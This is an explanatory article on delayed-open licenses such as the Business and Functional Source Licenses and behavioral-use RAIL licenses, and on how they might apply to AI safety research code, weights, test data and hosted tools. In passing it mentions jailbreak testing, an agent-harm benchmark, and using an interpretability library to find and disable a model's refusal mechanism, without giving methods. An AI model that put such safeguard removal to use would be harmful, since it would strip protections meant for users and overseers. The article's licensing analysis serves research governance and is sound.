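# Delayed-open and behavioral-use licenses for AI safety research software

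## What licenses control and what safety research software is made of

Delayed-open and behavioral-use licenses let owners publish software while withholding some of the rights that an open-source license grants. A delayed-open license lets anyone read the code immediately but reserves some uses for the owner until a date fixed in advance, called the change date, when the license becomes an open-source one. A behavioral-use license allows every use except those it lists. Software companies adopted delayed-open licenses mainly to hold off competitors. AI researchers wrote behavioral-use licenses to discourage harmful applications.

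Delayed-open and behavioral-use licenses might each apply to AI safety research software, meaning the code, model weights, datasets and hosted services that researchers use to interpret AI models or to evaluate them for dangerous or unwanted behavior. A tool for finding dangerous behavior in a model may also help produce it, so the tool's author has a reason to care who runs it and why. Whether a license can affect that depends on what a license is and which parts of the research it covers.

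### The default without a license

Copyright protects an original work, including a computer program, as soon as its author fixes it in tangible form, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*. The author need not register the work. USPTO's *Copyright basics* notes that this fits the rule in the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty, that protection must not depend on formalities. Once the work is fixed, only the owner may copy, adapt or distribute it, with some exceptions such as fair use.

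People may therefore read code posted on a public website without a license, but they may do little else with it. Choose License's *No License*, a guide from the code-hosting company GitHub, warns that anyone who copies, distributes or modifies such code risks a takedown or a lawsuit. Once other people have contributed, the original author can face the same risk, because each contributor owns a copyright too. GitHub's terms of service let users view a public repository and "fork" it (make their own copy on the site), but don't give them general permission to use, modify or share the code.

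Copyright protects a program's expression but not its ideas, algorithms or methods, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Computer Programs* states. A team that reads about an interpretability technique can therefore write its own implementation without infringing the copyright in the original code. Copyright also controls the use of a program only indirectly. In the United States, the owner's exclusive rights include copying, adapting and distributing a program, but there is no separate right over running it. The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009) requires the owner's permission to load or run a program only so far as doing so involves making a copy. The directive also entitles anyone with a right to use a program to observe, study and test how it functions while using it, and voids contract terms that remove this right.

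A license grants permissions beyond this default. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) break a license into a licensor, a licensee, the licensed property and the restrictions, which may concern territory, time, payment or behavior. Commercial software has long carried behavioral terms, such as "internal use only" or a ban on modifying the code. Contractor and colleagues propose putting such terms on AI work that its makers want to share widely.

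Some licenses rely on copyright alone, and others also rely on contract. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* points out that copyright can support only certain kinds of requirement, while a contract can impose a much larger range. However, a contract needs some form of agreement from the user. In both cases, the owner has to notice a violation and then go to court or arbitration to enforce the license.

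### The license families

| License family | Who may use the work | For what | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0) | Anyone | Any purpose, on condition of keeping notices | At once |
| Copyleft (GPL) | Anyone | Any purpose, but modified versions that a user distributes must carry the same license | At once |
| Source-available | Anyone may read the code | Only the uses that the owner has not reserved | At once, with no promise that the reserved uses will ever open up |
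| Delayed-open | Anyone may read the code | Unreserved uses before the change date, any purpose after it | Partly at once, fully on the change date |
| Behavioral-use | Anyone, unless other terms exclude them | Any purpose off the forbidden list, or only the purposes on a permitted list | At once, and the restrictions do not lapse |

The license families overlap. A delayed-open license is source-available until its change date, and a license for published source code is also source-available if it has a behavioral-use clause. Writers also use the terms differently. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licenses, dislikes "permissive" as the opposite of "copyleft" because it makes copyleft conditions sound like restrictions, but the usage has persisted. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) applies the name RAIL (Responsible AI License)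 to any license with behavioral-use clauses, whereas the initiative that coined the name also requires a pass-on clause, which obliges licensees to impose the same restrictions on later users.

*Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024) uses a broader term than "delayed-open license", one that also covers plans to open the code after an event, such as the next version or a funding target. The paper adds that owners do not always follow through on stated intentions to open their code later. A license that sets a date for opening the code, such as the Business Source License, depends less on the owner's goodwill.

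### The rule that both new kinds break

Clause 6 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) bars any license from restricting use of a program "in a specific field of endeavor", and gives business and genetic research as examples. Clause 5 bars discrimination against persons or groups. According to the annotation to clause 6, the drafters wanted business users in the community and saw bans on commercial use as traps. But the clause covers every field, so a license that bans weapons research also fails the definition. The Open Source Initiative accepts this consequence in its FAQ: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." An open-source license may remind users that export control laws exist, but it may not make those laws license terms.

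The GNU Project's older Free Software Definition sets nearly the same requirements through four freedoms. Freedom 0 is to run the program as you wish, for any purpose. Freedom 1 is to study and change it, freedom 2 is to redistribute copies, and freedom 3 is to distribute modified versions. The GNU Project explains that freedom 0 concerns the user's purpose, not the developer's. The freedoms must also be permanent, so a license is not free if the developer can revoke it from a user who has done nothing wrong.

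Richard Stallman, who founded the GNU Project, argues that software should be treated more strictly than art. He reasons that people need control over the practical jobs they do, so they need control over the programs that do those jobs. A painting does no such job, so a license that lets people share it but not sell it does them no comparable harm. Christopher Moran quotes Stallman's argument in *Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part II/II)* (The Gradient, 2021) and complains that it denies software authors a middle position between openness and control that authors of other works have.

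Delayed-open and behavioral-use licenses both give up the rule that software may be used for any purpose. A delayed-open license restricts use temporarily, and the restriction is usually on commercial use. If it restricts only commercial use, a malicious user with no commercial purpose can use the software from the first day, and anyone can use it for any purpose after the change date. A behavioral-use license restricts conduct directly, and its restrictions are permanent.

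### Interpretability and evaluation tools

Interpretability tools help researchers work out why a model produces the outputs it does. A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which nobody can simply read as an explanation. LIME, an older method that Contractor and colleagues describe, makes many slightly altered versions of a single input and records the model's answer to each. It then fits a much simpler model to those answers to show which features of the input mattered most. Because LIME needs only the model's answers, it can work with a model that the researcher reaches only over the internet. Other tools record the intermediate values a network computes and test which of them drive its behavior, which generally requires access to the weights.

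An evaluation tool consists of a set of tasks, the code that feeds them to a model, and a method of grading what the model does. *AgentHarm*, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, tests agents, which are AI systems that use external tools and carry out multi-stage tasks. It measures how harmful they can be, including when a user tries a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Such a test has to contain harmful requests, so its data may call for more caution than the code that runs it.

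### Code, weights, test data and hosted access

A safety study can have four layers: code, model weights, test data, and access to a model or tool that someone else hosts. Responsible AI Licenses' *From RAIL to Open RAIL* similarly divides AI work into data, application or service, model, and source code, and gives each a letter so that a license's name shows what it restricts. Parts of the same project can have different licenses. For example, the license for the language model BLOOM restricts how people use the model and its derivatives, while the underlying source code stays under ordinary open-source terms. For academic releases, Responsible AI Licenses' *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses* offers separate texts for models and source code, and researchers who publish both can use both.

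Copyright fits code best, though rivals remain free to rewrite it. Weights do not inherit the license of the code that trained them. The Gradient essay compares them to a picture drawn in GIMP, a free image editor whose license does not cover what artists make with it. It is also unsettled whether copyright covers weights at all. Chae, Kim and colleagues think this is unlikely because copyright requires a human author (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). If they are right, a license on weights would have to bind people mainly as a contract. Weights can also be subject to several licenses at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek released smaller models under the MIT license, but the licenses of the models it built them on also apply.

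Test data needs its own terms because, as Chae and colleagues note, traditional open-source licenses do not settle who owns training data or prompts, or who may use them. A listing for the AgentHarm data on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, gives the license as "other" and links to a separate file.

Users with hosted access never receive a copy of the program. The Open Source Initiative explains that letting people call a program on a server does not count as distributing it in the ordinary sense, so it does not trigger the duties in most copyleft licenses. (The Affero GPL is an exception, and requires the operator to offer users the source code.) The provider's terms of service govern use instead, and the provider can enforce them by closing an account. OpenAI took this approach with its language model GPT-3, which researchers could use only through OpenAI's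 cloud service. Developers who publish weights cannot cut off access like this, and Chae and colleagues observe that these developers often have no practical way to monitor what happens after release.

Suppose a team tests whether a modified open-weight model will help with cyberattacks. It might publish its test code under the MIT license, release the modified weights under the original model's terms, put the attack prompts under a license that forbids training on them, and run a comparison on a commercial model under that provider's terms of service. Another team that wants to repeat the whole study has to comply with all four sets of terms, but someone who wants only the test code has to comply only with the MIT license. A restriction on one component matters only to people who need that component and cannot easily replace it. Code is often easy to rewrite, but weights may be expensive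 to reproduce. The Gradient essay cites a training cost of about $4.6 million for GPT-3, a model from 2020, and Contractor and colleagues cite more than $10 million.

### Licenses, use policies and gates

Licenses, acceptable use policies and gated access are different things, though people often speak of them as one. An acceptable use policy is a list of forbidden uses, and it generally binds people only if a license or contract incorporates it. The license for Meta's Llama models incorporates Meta's policy. Chae and colleagues found that Alibaba also publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0, and that neither the license nor the models' documentation mentions the policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights, does not require users to accept anything, and has a closed list of conditions for redistribution, so on their reading it leaves no room for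 limits on use. Someone who downloads such a model could therefore ignore the policy and still comply with the license.

Gated access sets conditions that users must meet before they can download a file. On Hugging Face, an owner can grant access automatically to anyone who agrees to share contact details, or review each request by hand. Meta's *Hugging Face* download guide describes manual review: the applicant fills in a form, accepts the license and waits, possibly for a few days, while Meta reviews the information. Accepting the terms does not guarantee access. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart gives an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology and reports that a request for Meta's image model SAM 3 failed. The user asked for the request to be reconsidered, citing non-commercial research and promising to comply with the license. This is a single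 account with no reason given for the refusal, but it shows an owner choosing who gets access, which the text of a public license does not do by itself. Once an approved user passes the file to someone else, however, the gate cannot control that copy, and only the license terms still apply.

A license may affect who gets a safety tool, what they do with it, or neither. If it affects access, some people will get the tool later or not at all. If it affects conduct, people who have the tool will avoid a forbidden use because of the terms, or face consequences for ignoring them. If it affects neither, the restriction only states the author's wishes.

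## How delayed-open licenses work

Software owners were opening their code after a delay well before any license made this automatic. Around 1998, L. Peter Deutsch began publishing new versions of Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents, under terms that prohibited commercial redistribution, then releasing each version under the GPL after about a year. Schoen and colleagues found no earlier notable case in their survey of delayed publication, which the Open Source Initiative published in January 2024.

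Sentry, a company that sells error-monitoring software, paid for the survey together with the Initiative's individual members. Sentry had a stake in the subject because it had published its own delayed-open license two months earlier. Schoen and colleagues state that neither Sentry nor the Initiative influenced their examples or conclusions. They collected cases through an open call and describe the result as selective, so the survey is better evidence of how many forms the practice takes than of how common it is.

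Owners who delay open release of their software now mostly set a date instead of waiting for an event, according to the survey. The successive owners of Qt, a toolkit for building graphical interfaces, promised KDE, a desktop project that depended on it, an open version within 12 months of any proprietary one. They generally released the open version sooner, and KDE never needed the guarantee.

Neither Ghostscript nor Qt uses a delay today. Ghostscript's later owners found that the delay had little effect on whether companies paid, and now offer both an open-source license and a paid one. The survey concludes that only companies use delays, but it also lists the Child Mind Institute, a mental health nonprofit whose case is closer to research software. The institute wrote a license that limited its MindLogger app to noncommercial use for three years. By 2023 it had moved the app to an open-source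 license with no delay.

Judging by the survey, a delay is most likely to benefit the software's owner when the software changes fast and customers need the newest features. If a year-old version is good enough, customers have little reason to pay for the current one. Schoen and colleagues also suspect that the benefits of open source shrink as the delay grows, but they did not test this.

### The Business Source License

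Deutsch's company had to release each old version of Ghostscript again under the GPL. The Business Source License was the first to write the switch to an open-source license into its own terms, according to *The complexity of BUSL transformation* (Brockmeier, 2024). Michael Widenius and Linus Nyman proposed it in 2013, and Widenius's database company MariaDB first applied it in 2016, to a product called MaxScale. The current version, 1.1, dates from 2017.

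The license has a fixed text and a short block of blanks that the owner fills in. Matuschak's *Business Software License* reproduces a copy that Sentry once used. Sentry filled in the owner, the "Licensed Work" (its own software), an additional use grant, a change date of April 15, 2024, and Apache 2.0 as the change license. MariaDB's *Adopting and Developing BSL Software* explains that version 1.1 dropped the word "Software" so that owners could use the license for works other than software. The owner of a safety test set could therefore try it on the data as well as the code.

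The *Business Source License 1.1*, as listed in SPDX's public catalog of standard licenses, allows anyone to copy, modify and redistribute the work and make "non-production use" of it. Any other use requires buying a commercial license. The text does not define "production", and the lawyer Kyle Mitchell knows of no definition that the law would supply. He expects an American court to look at what people in the software business mean by the word (*Open Core Ventures Source Available License Version 1.0*, 2026). He has also called "non-production" hardly more precise than "non-commercial", though technical people probably feel that it is (*HashiCorp's New Licensing*, 2023).

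According to MariaDB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, customers may use its products for free in test and development environments. That explanation fits a database better than an evaluation toolkit, which is normally used for testing. A student who runs the toolkit for a paper is probably not using it in production. An AI company that runs it before every release to decide whether a model is ready has a weaker case for calling its use non-production, even though its customers never use the toolkit.

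In the **additional use grant**, the owner can permit some production use or write "None". Sentry's old grant allowed any use except offering the software commercially to outsiders as an application-monitoring service. Schoen and colleagues report that most adopters have written something similar, so that customers can run the software in production but rivals cannot sell it as a service. The grant can only add permissions. Version 1.0 instead had a "Use Limitation", which described when people could *not* use the software. MariaDB reversed it to give users of different products more consistent expectations.

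**Change date.** Each version opens on the date the owner chooses or on the fourth anniversary of its first public distribution, whichever comes first. Schoen and colleagues list sixteen well-known projects under the license. Eight set the date at four years from release, four at three years, and ArcticDB at two. Two others count in calendar years. DragonflyDB lists five years, but the cap would open each version after four. MariaDB recommends four years for most software and suggests that a shorter delay may attract more outside contributions to software that changes quickly.

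The **change license** is the open-source license, named by the owner at the start, that applies after the change date. The conversion needs no further action from the owner. The change license must be the GPL, version 2 or later, or a license whose code can be included in a program under one of those versions. The owner may offer other licenses too, as long as at least one meets this condition. Fourteen of the sixteen projects chose Apache 2.0.

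Until then, all copies and modified versions stay under the Business Source License, so a user who improves a toolkit cannot republish the result under MIT. Distributing the toolkit in combination with GPL code is also a problem, because the GPL does not allow the ban on production use. A user who breaks the terms automatically loses all rights under the license, for every version of the work, and the license provides no period for correcting the violation.

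### The Functional Source License

Sentry used the Business Source License from 2019 and later replaced it. Sentry's *Introducing the Functional Source License* gives two reasons for the change. A four-year delay is so long in software that the eventual opening can look like a token effort, and the additional use grant is free-form, so the license's terms vary from one owner to the next. A company's compliance department therefore has to read each owner's grant instead of approving the license once.

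The Functional Source License therefore has almost no blanks. The delay is two years, and the only future licenses are Apache 2.0 and MIT. In place of the ban on production use there is a ban on "Competing Use". SPDX's *Functional Source License, Version 1.1, ALv2 Future License* has the Apache version of the text, which defines competing use as making the software available to others in a commercial product or service that does one of these things:

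- substitutes for the software;
- substitutes for another product that the owner already offers using the software when it publishes that version;
- offers the same or substantially similar functionality.

Anyone may use the software for any other purpose. The license names internal use, non-commercial education, non-commercial research, and professional services for a client who complies with it. If an evaluation toolkit carried these terms, a university could use it for research, and a bank could test its own chatbot with it or have a consultant help. A startup could not sell the toolkit as a rival evaluation service during the first two years. Misuse with no commercial purpose would not count as competing.

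The future license is also more explicit than in MariaDB's Business Source License. The owner "irrevocably" grants an Apache or MIT license when the version comes out, and the license takes effect two years later. The Business Source License does not use the word "irrevocably". The earlier permissions continue alongside the Apache or MIT license, whereas under the Business Source License the change license replaces them.

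### Fair Source and the Elastic License

In 2024 Sentry started Fair Source, an initiative that gives companies a name other than "open source" for this kind of licensing. Fair Source software must be publicly readable, must allow use, modification and redistribution "with minimal restrictions to protect the producer's business model", and must become open source after a delay. The founders treat public code and eventual opening as firm requirements, but invite companies to experiment with the restrictions. Fair Source recommends Sentry's Functional Source License. It also accepts the Business Source License and the Fair Core License, a variant of Sentry's license that supports paid features unlocked by a key.

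A license that reserved a tool for safety research would not fit this definition well, even if it had a change date. The definition allows restrictions that protect the owner's business, whereas this restriction would protect people from misuse. The founders might interpret the second requirement broadly enough to include such a license, but the definition does not oblige them to.

The Elastic License 2.0 does not meet the requirement of eventual opening, because it has no change date and no change license. Elastic, the company behind the search software Elasticsearch, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the software under this license, with three limits. Users may not remove legal notices, get around the license keys, or offer the software to others as a hosted or managed service that gives access to a substantial set of its features. A version published in 2026 will still carry the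 hosting ban in 2036 unless the owner relicenses it.

Under Elastic's own examples, the Elastic License's hosting ban covers a service that gives customers direct access to substantial parts of the software. It doesn't cover a cat-picture website that runs its search box on Elasticsearch, or a contractor who sets up the software for a client's internal use. A researcher could run a safety tool under this license on any model, but a company would need separate permission to host it for others. Arize Phoenix, which developers use to trace and evaluate AI applications, carries this license. The Elastic License is more forgiving of mistakes than the Business Source License, because a first-time violator who stops within 30 days of a notice gets the license back retroactively.

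### One toolkit, two versions

If a team publishes version 1.0 of an evaluation toolkit on March 1, 2026, and version 1.1 on September 1, 2026, the delay before the open license takes effect runs separately for each version, starting on its publication date.

| Version | Published | Open source under a two-year term | Open source under a four-year term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | March 1, 2026 | March 1, 2028 | March 1, 2030 |
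| 1.1 | September 1, 2026 | September 1, 2028 | September 1, 2030 |

Suppose also that version 1.0 has a bug that makes it count some of a model's refusals as harmful answers, and that version 1.1 fixes it. Under the two-year term, anyone may use the buggy version 1.0 for any purpose from March 2028, but the corrected code stays under the restricted license for another six months. A company that wants to sell evaluations based on version 1.0 in the meantime has to write its own fix. Under the four-year term, the same thing happens two years later.

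The gap remains as long as the team keeps working. In March 2028, the newest open version is two years old and has none of the tests or fixes the team has added since. This affects only people with a reserved use, since the restricted license lets other researchers run the latest version.

Packagers for the Linux distribution Fedora discussed this problem in 2024, when a version of MaxScale reached its change date. Brockmeier reports that the public branch for that version also contained files with later change dates, apparently because MariaDB set a new date each time it fixed a bug. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, thought it somewhat risky to package code that might mix restricted and open files. The packagers also asked whether they could write their own versions of later security fixes. One of them, Daniel Berrangé, warned that a short fix might be identical to MariaDB's, which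 was still restricted. The discussion ended without a plan. An owner can avoid most of these problems by publishing a clean copy of the old version with the fixes and the new license, as Berrangé suggested.

It can be hard to tell what counts as a version. If the toolkit team publishes a correction in June 2026, between its two releases, the correction opens in June 2028 under the Functional Source License, because the two years run separately for every published change, according to Fair Source's *FSL*. The Business Source License also applies version by version, but Schoen and colleagues found that most projects had no clear system for updating its dates as development continued. Materialize, a data-processing product, uses a bot to reset the date every day to exactly four years ahead. Mitchell (2023), in *A Short, Simple Template for Scheduled Relicensing*, instead recommends including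 a complete notice with a fixed date in every release, so that users don't have to rely on a repository or company website that may change.

Software versions released under delayed-open licenses do become open source. Finally FOSS, a website that tracks these conversions, lists two for November 16, 2026. A version of Materialize moved from the Business Source License to Apache 2.0 after four years, and a version of the budgeting application monetr moved from the Functional Source License to MIT after two. The site calculates conversion dates from release dates and each project's stated delay, so it shows which code people may now use freely but doesn't measure demand for that code.

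### A grant for safety research

The additional use grant is the obvious place to favor safety research. A team could write, for example, "You may make production use of the Licensed Work to study or evaluate the safety of AI models." That sentence would comply with the license because it only adds to what users may already do.

Owners have already written grants that depend on who the user is. EMQ Technologies publishes EMQX, messaging software for connected devices, under the Business Source License. ScanCode LicenseDB's *EMQ Additional Use Grant for BSL 1.1* shows that since version 5.9.0 most users may run only a single node in production, but educational and nonprofit organizations are exempt if they are not seeking commercial profit. An owner can also approve grants case by case. The cryptocurrency exchange protocol Uniswap uses the license for part of its version 4 code, and its governing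 body can approve further grants until that code moves to the MIT license on June 15, 2027. A safety organization could have a committee approve grants for laboratories that apply.

Such a grant would reserve production use for safety research, but not all use. Owners who adopt the Business Source License promise MariaDB and their users that the grant will not further restrict the basic right, and that they will not otherwise modify the license. Everyone else therefore keeps the right to non-production use, including people who want the toolkit for developing attacks. An owner who deletes that right loses permission to use MariaDB's text and the trademarked name. The Functional Source License is even less flexible because it has no additional use grant, and an owner who changes its terms must rename it.

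A team that wants to exclude every use except safety research needs a different starting license, and it can add the delay separately. *PolyForm Countdown* (Mitchell, 2023) provides a one-page grant that adds the delay. The owner attaches it to a release under any license, fills in a date and pastes in the future terms. The grant covers only that release, and no contributor can revoke it before it starts. Because the owner grants the future license on the day of release, users do not have to rely on a promise. One of Mitchell's examples begins with a noncommercial license and changes to MIT after three years. A team could begin with a license for safety research only and change to Apache 2.0 after two. Sentry's complaint about custom grants would apply more strongly here, because every prospective user would have to study an unfamiliar license and decide whether their project counts as safety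 research.

Whichever text the team chooses, the limit on a version ends when that version becomes open source. The Business Source License requires a change license compatible with the GPL, which does not allow extra restrictions on use. The team can drop or narrow its additional use grant for later versions, but according to MariaDB's guidance, such edits do not affect versions already published. PolyForm Countdown would let a team name another restricted license as the future terms and keep a ban on misuse, but the result would no longer be a delayed-open license. Under a two-year term, someone barred from using version 1.0 of the toolkit in 2026 could use it for any purpose starting March 1, 2028, and would be missing only the team's later changes.

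## How behavioral-use licenses work

Behavioral-use licenses have no change date, so an author who chooses one must decide at release which uses to permanently forbid. AI researchers began writing these licenses because they disliked the usual choice between publishing their work without limits and not publishing it at all.

### From GPT-2 to BLOOM

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it released only a much smaller version. It withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Contractor and colleagues cite this decision and the later decision to offer GPT-3 only as a cloud service as examples of the problem they wanted to solve. They point out that some developers do not want to withhold their work and others cannot release it in pieces. A license lets these developers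 release the whole work to everyone while prohibiting certain uses.

The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) Initiative, which includes Contractor and most of the co-authors, has promoted this idea since 2019. Its first licenses were for source code and finished software, not for models. To explain why developers might want these licenses, the initiative gives the example of an AI tool that speeds up cancer diagnosis but also works in a surveillance system.

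Contractor and colleagues took some of their sample clauses from ethical guidelines. The Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for AI, opposes systems that spread lies, and the matching clause forbids using the software to distribute "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda". They based other clauses on the known weaknesses of particular models. A weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States performed very poorly elsewhere, so the sample clause for it forbids using it to forecast the weather in any other region. They offer these clauses as illustrations and do not argue for any of them.

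BigScience (2022), an international research collaboration, applied the idea to its language model BLOOM, with a license it developed with the initiative. The license has thirteen restrictions, based partly on the project's ethical charter and partly on the model's documented limitations. Three months later, BigScience published a slightly modified general version for other models. For example, the BLOOM license forbids impersonating others, while the general version forbids it only without their consent.

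### Grant, restrictions, pass-on clause and remedies

A RAIL opens with a grant much like that of a permissive license. BLOOM's license gives users a free, worldwide and "irrevocable" copyright license to copy, adapt, sublicense and distribute the work, subject to its terms. The grant covers the model, its derivatives and the "Complementary Material", which includes the scripts that BigScience used to benchmark and evaluate the model. The list of forbidden uses does not cover this material, so someone who runs the evaluation scripts on a different model is not bound by it.

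BigScience defines derivatives broadly enough to include any model trained on BLOOM's outputs or internal values to perform similarly to BLOOM. An interpretability researcher might train a small classifier on those internal values to detect when BLOOM is making something up. The classifier may fall outside the definition because it is not meant to perform like BLOOM, but the definition also includes "works based on the Model", which might cover it.

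The pass-on clause applies to anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative, and hosting the model for others counts as distribution. Distributors may add their own terms, including commercial ones, but they must include BLOOM's restrictions in every agreement as "an enforceable provision" and tell later users about them. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, points out that distributors must make the restrictions enforceable but are not clearly required to enforce them. If someone used a company's improved version of a BigScience model to harass a person online, Mitchell cannot tell from the license whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing.

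He suggests that a stronger license could require distributors to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to the original developers. It could also let the people harmed enforce the terms themselves. The reporting duty would be especially useful to a safety tool's developer, who otherwise has little chance of learning what others do with the tool on their own computers.

BLOOM's license has no clause that ends a user's rights after misuse. BigScience reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, but it has no obvious way to do so once the weights are on someone else's machine. BigCode, a later project that built models for writing code, made compliance with the restrictions "a condition to the grants". That gives the owner a better argument that a violator no longer has permission to use the model.

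The RAIL Initiative's *Responsible AI Source Code License* (2022) has much harsher remedies. After a forbidden use, the owner may end the license, disable the software through instructions built into it, and demand the return or destruction of every copy. The owner may also notify everyone affected and post a notice of the violation for a year. (The notice has to state that the *licensor* broke the license, apparently a drafting slip, which also appears in Contractor and colleagues' sample license.) Disabling instructions are a weak remedy for source code, since a user who can edit the code can delete them.

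### What the names mean

In the initiative's naming system, "Open" means that the work is free of charge and that users may relicense it on any terms that keep the use restrictions. An OpenRAIL is therefore not an open-source license. According to the RAIL Initiative's FAQ, a RAIL without this prefix can be fully proprietary, or it can allow only research and forbid distributing modified versions. The research-only kind is usually called ResearchRAIL. The version in the RAIL Initiative's *RAIL license generator frontend*, a web tool that assembles licenses from a menu, does allow derivatives but limits use to academic and research purposes.

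The letters in a license's name show what it restricts: D for data, A for applications and services, M for models and S for source code. An OpenRAIL-M restricts only the model, while a RAIL-MS restricts the model and the source code. The initiative places "libraries and toolkits" under S, so an interpretability library would need an S license, and a hosted version would need an A license. A test set would presumably come under D, although the initiative's fuller definition of data mentions only datasets used to train models.

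### Source-code RAILs

The initiative's sample source-code license forbids uses in four areas: surveillance, unlabeled realistic synthetic media, health care and crime prediction. It does not mention cyberattacks, weapons or the removal of a model's safeguards. If an interpretability library carried this license unchanged, the listed restrictions would not prohibit someone from using the library to find and disable the part of a model responsible for refusing dangerous requests.

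The same license would hinder some safety work. It forbids using the software to infer a person's race, gender or health, with a narrow exception for accessibility features. A toolkit that estimates the race of people in photographs to compare a model's error rates across groups would violate this term, even though its purpose is to find discrimination. The developer of a safety tool would have to write a new list of restrictions, and the initiative recommends consulting a legal expert before changing them.

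The Responsible AI Licenses initiative offers an open version and a research-only version of its license for code that accompanies research papers. It explains that limiting use to research makes it safe to relax some of the other restrictions. AAAI's *RAIL License* (2023) announced that researchers whose papers were accepted by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, could release their code and models under these licenses.

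Code is also easier than weights to copy in pieces, so the initiative advises authors to refer to the license in every file, and preferably in every function. Someone who copies a single function then at least copies the notice with it.

### One restriction in three licenses

Small differences in wording can change who may use a model. BigScience forbids using BLOOM "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* instead forbids the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession" and lists medicine among its examples. Google's 2024 *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* has nearly the same wording as Meta's.

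A licensed doctor who uses a model to help interpret a blood test breaks BLOOM's license but not the professional-practice clause in Meta's or Google's policy. An app that offers diagnoses with no doctor involved also breaks BLOOM's license, but whether it breaks the Meta or Google clause depends on whether local law treats the app as practicing medicine. BLOOM's ban is simpler to apply, but it rules out good uses along with bad ones. Google also includes its professional-practice clause in the *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers models made for medicine. A ban like BLOOM's would forbid the main use of those models.

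BigScience's wording also creates a problem for evaluators. A team testing whether BLOOM gives dangerous medical advice has to get the model to produce such advice. The team could argue that it does not "provide" the advice if no patient sees it, but the license has no exception for testing.

Other clauses affect safety research more directly. Google's Gemma policy forbids attempts "to override or circumvent safety filters", which, read literally, describes a jailbreak test. BigScience forbids generating text "in any context" without disclosing that a machine wrote it. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, where yjernite invited comments on the license, a researcher replied that this clause affects the whole field of linguistic steganography, the study of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. A disclosure would draw attention to text that is meant to look ordinary.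 Meta's Llama 3 policy has a narrower rule against representing outputs as human-generated. A researcher could comply by making no claim about who wrote the text.

### What outsiders can check

Owners can notice violations of some restrictions much more easily than others. The table uses examples from the BLOOM license and from the additional use grant for the messaging software EMQX.

| Restriction on | Example | What an outsider can check |
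|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No false information "with the purpose of harming others" (BLOOM) | The false information, if it is public, but not the purpose behind it |
| Field | No medical advice (BLOOM) | Public products, but not internal use |
| User | Exemption for educational and nonprofit organizations (EMQX) | The organization's status, once the owner knows who the user is |
| Scale | A single node in production for most users (EMQX) | Little without the user's records, though the size of a public service may give a hint |

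Restrictions on a user's purpose are the hardest to check, especially when they are vague. The license for JSON, a common data format, requires that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues expect most users to convince themselves that they comply.

Some of BigScience's clauses avoid part of this problem by also covering effects. The license forbids any use that "has the effect of" discriminating based on legally protected characteristics, whatever the user intended. An outsider can sometimes measure such an effect, for example by sending a hiring system pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender.

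Misuse of interpretability tools is harder to detect than misuse of chatbots. A chatbot's harassing messages reach a victim who can complain, but a company can analyze its own model without anyone outside seeing the result. Contractor and colleagues similarly observe that unlicensed use of spelling-correction software is harder to spot than unlicensed use of an online photo. For hard-to-detect cases, they suggest that owners require annual audits or regular reports of use. These would help the owner of an interpretability library but also create paperwork for every honest user, and a small research team may have nobody to read the reports.

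### Limiting an interpretability library to safety research

Suppose that a team publishes a library that records a model's internal values and finds which of them precede a given kind of error. The team wants to support safety research without helping anyone build more powerful models. Its license might contain this clause:

> You may use the Library only for research on the safety of AI models. You may not use it to increase the capabilities of any AI model.

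A university lab uses the library to work out how a model does arithmetic. The library's developers would probably welcome this, since understanding how models work can help safety researchers later. But arithmetic is not a safety topic, so the first sentence may exclude the project. If the lab finds out why the model gets long sums wrong and tests a correction, it has also improved the model's arithmetic, which the second sentence forbids.

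A bank has a customer-service chatbot that sometimes invents fees. Its engineers use the library to find the internal values that precede an invented fee, then retrain the model to prevent the error. They could reasonably call this safety work, because false information about fees harms customers, so the first sentence arguably allows it. But a chatbot that answers more questions correctly is also more capable, so the second sentence arguably forbids the same work.

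**An AI developer** runs the same analysis on a model that writes software. It finds the values that precede a programming mistake and retrains the model to make fewer such mistakes, so that the model can complete longer projects. The team wanted to prevent this use, but the developer has called the same functions as the bank, used the results in the same way, and can truthfully describe the work as improving reliability.

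The clause fails because it depends on a distinction between safety and capability that is absent from the analysis. The team could instead restrict who uses the library or what users do with the results.

| User | "Safety research only" | "Universities and nonprofits only" | "No use of results to change a model that you offer to others" |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed if the lab keeps the corrected model to itself |
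| Bank | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI developer | Forbidden, but hard to tell from the bank | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Limiting use to universities and nonprofits makes it clearest whether a use is allowed, but it excludes safety researchers at companies and lets a university use the library to build more powerful models. A rule against using the library to change models is easier to check than a rule about purpose, because an auditor could look for the change in training records. But it stops a company from using the library to remove a dangerous behavior before release. If the team adds an exception for safety repairs, it again has to decide what counts as safety.

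None of these versions stops the developer from reading the university lab's paper and writing its own code for the method.

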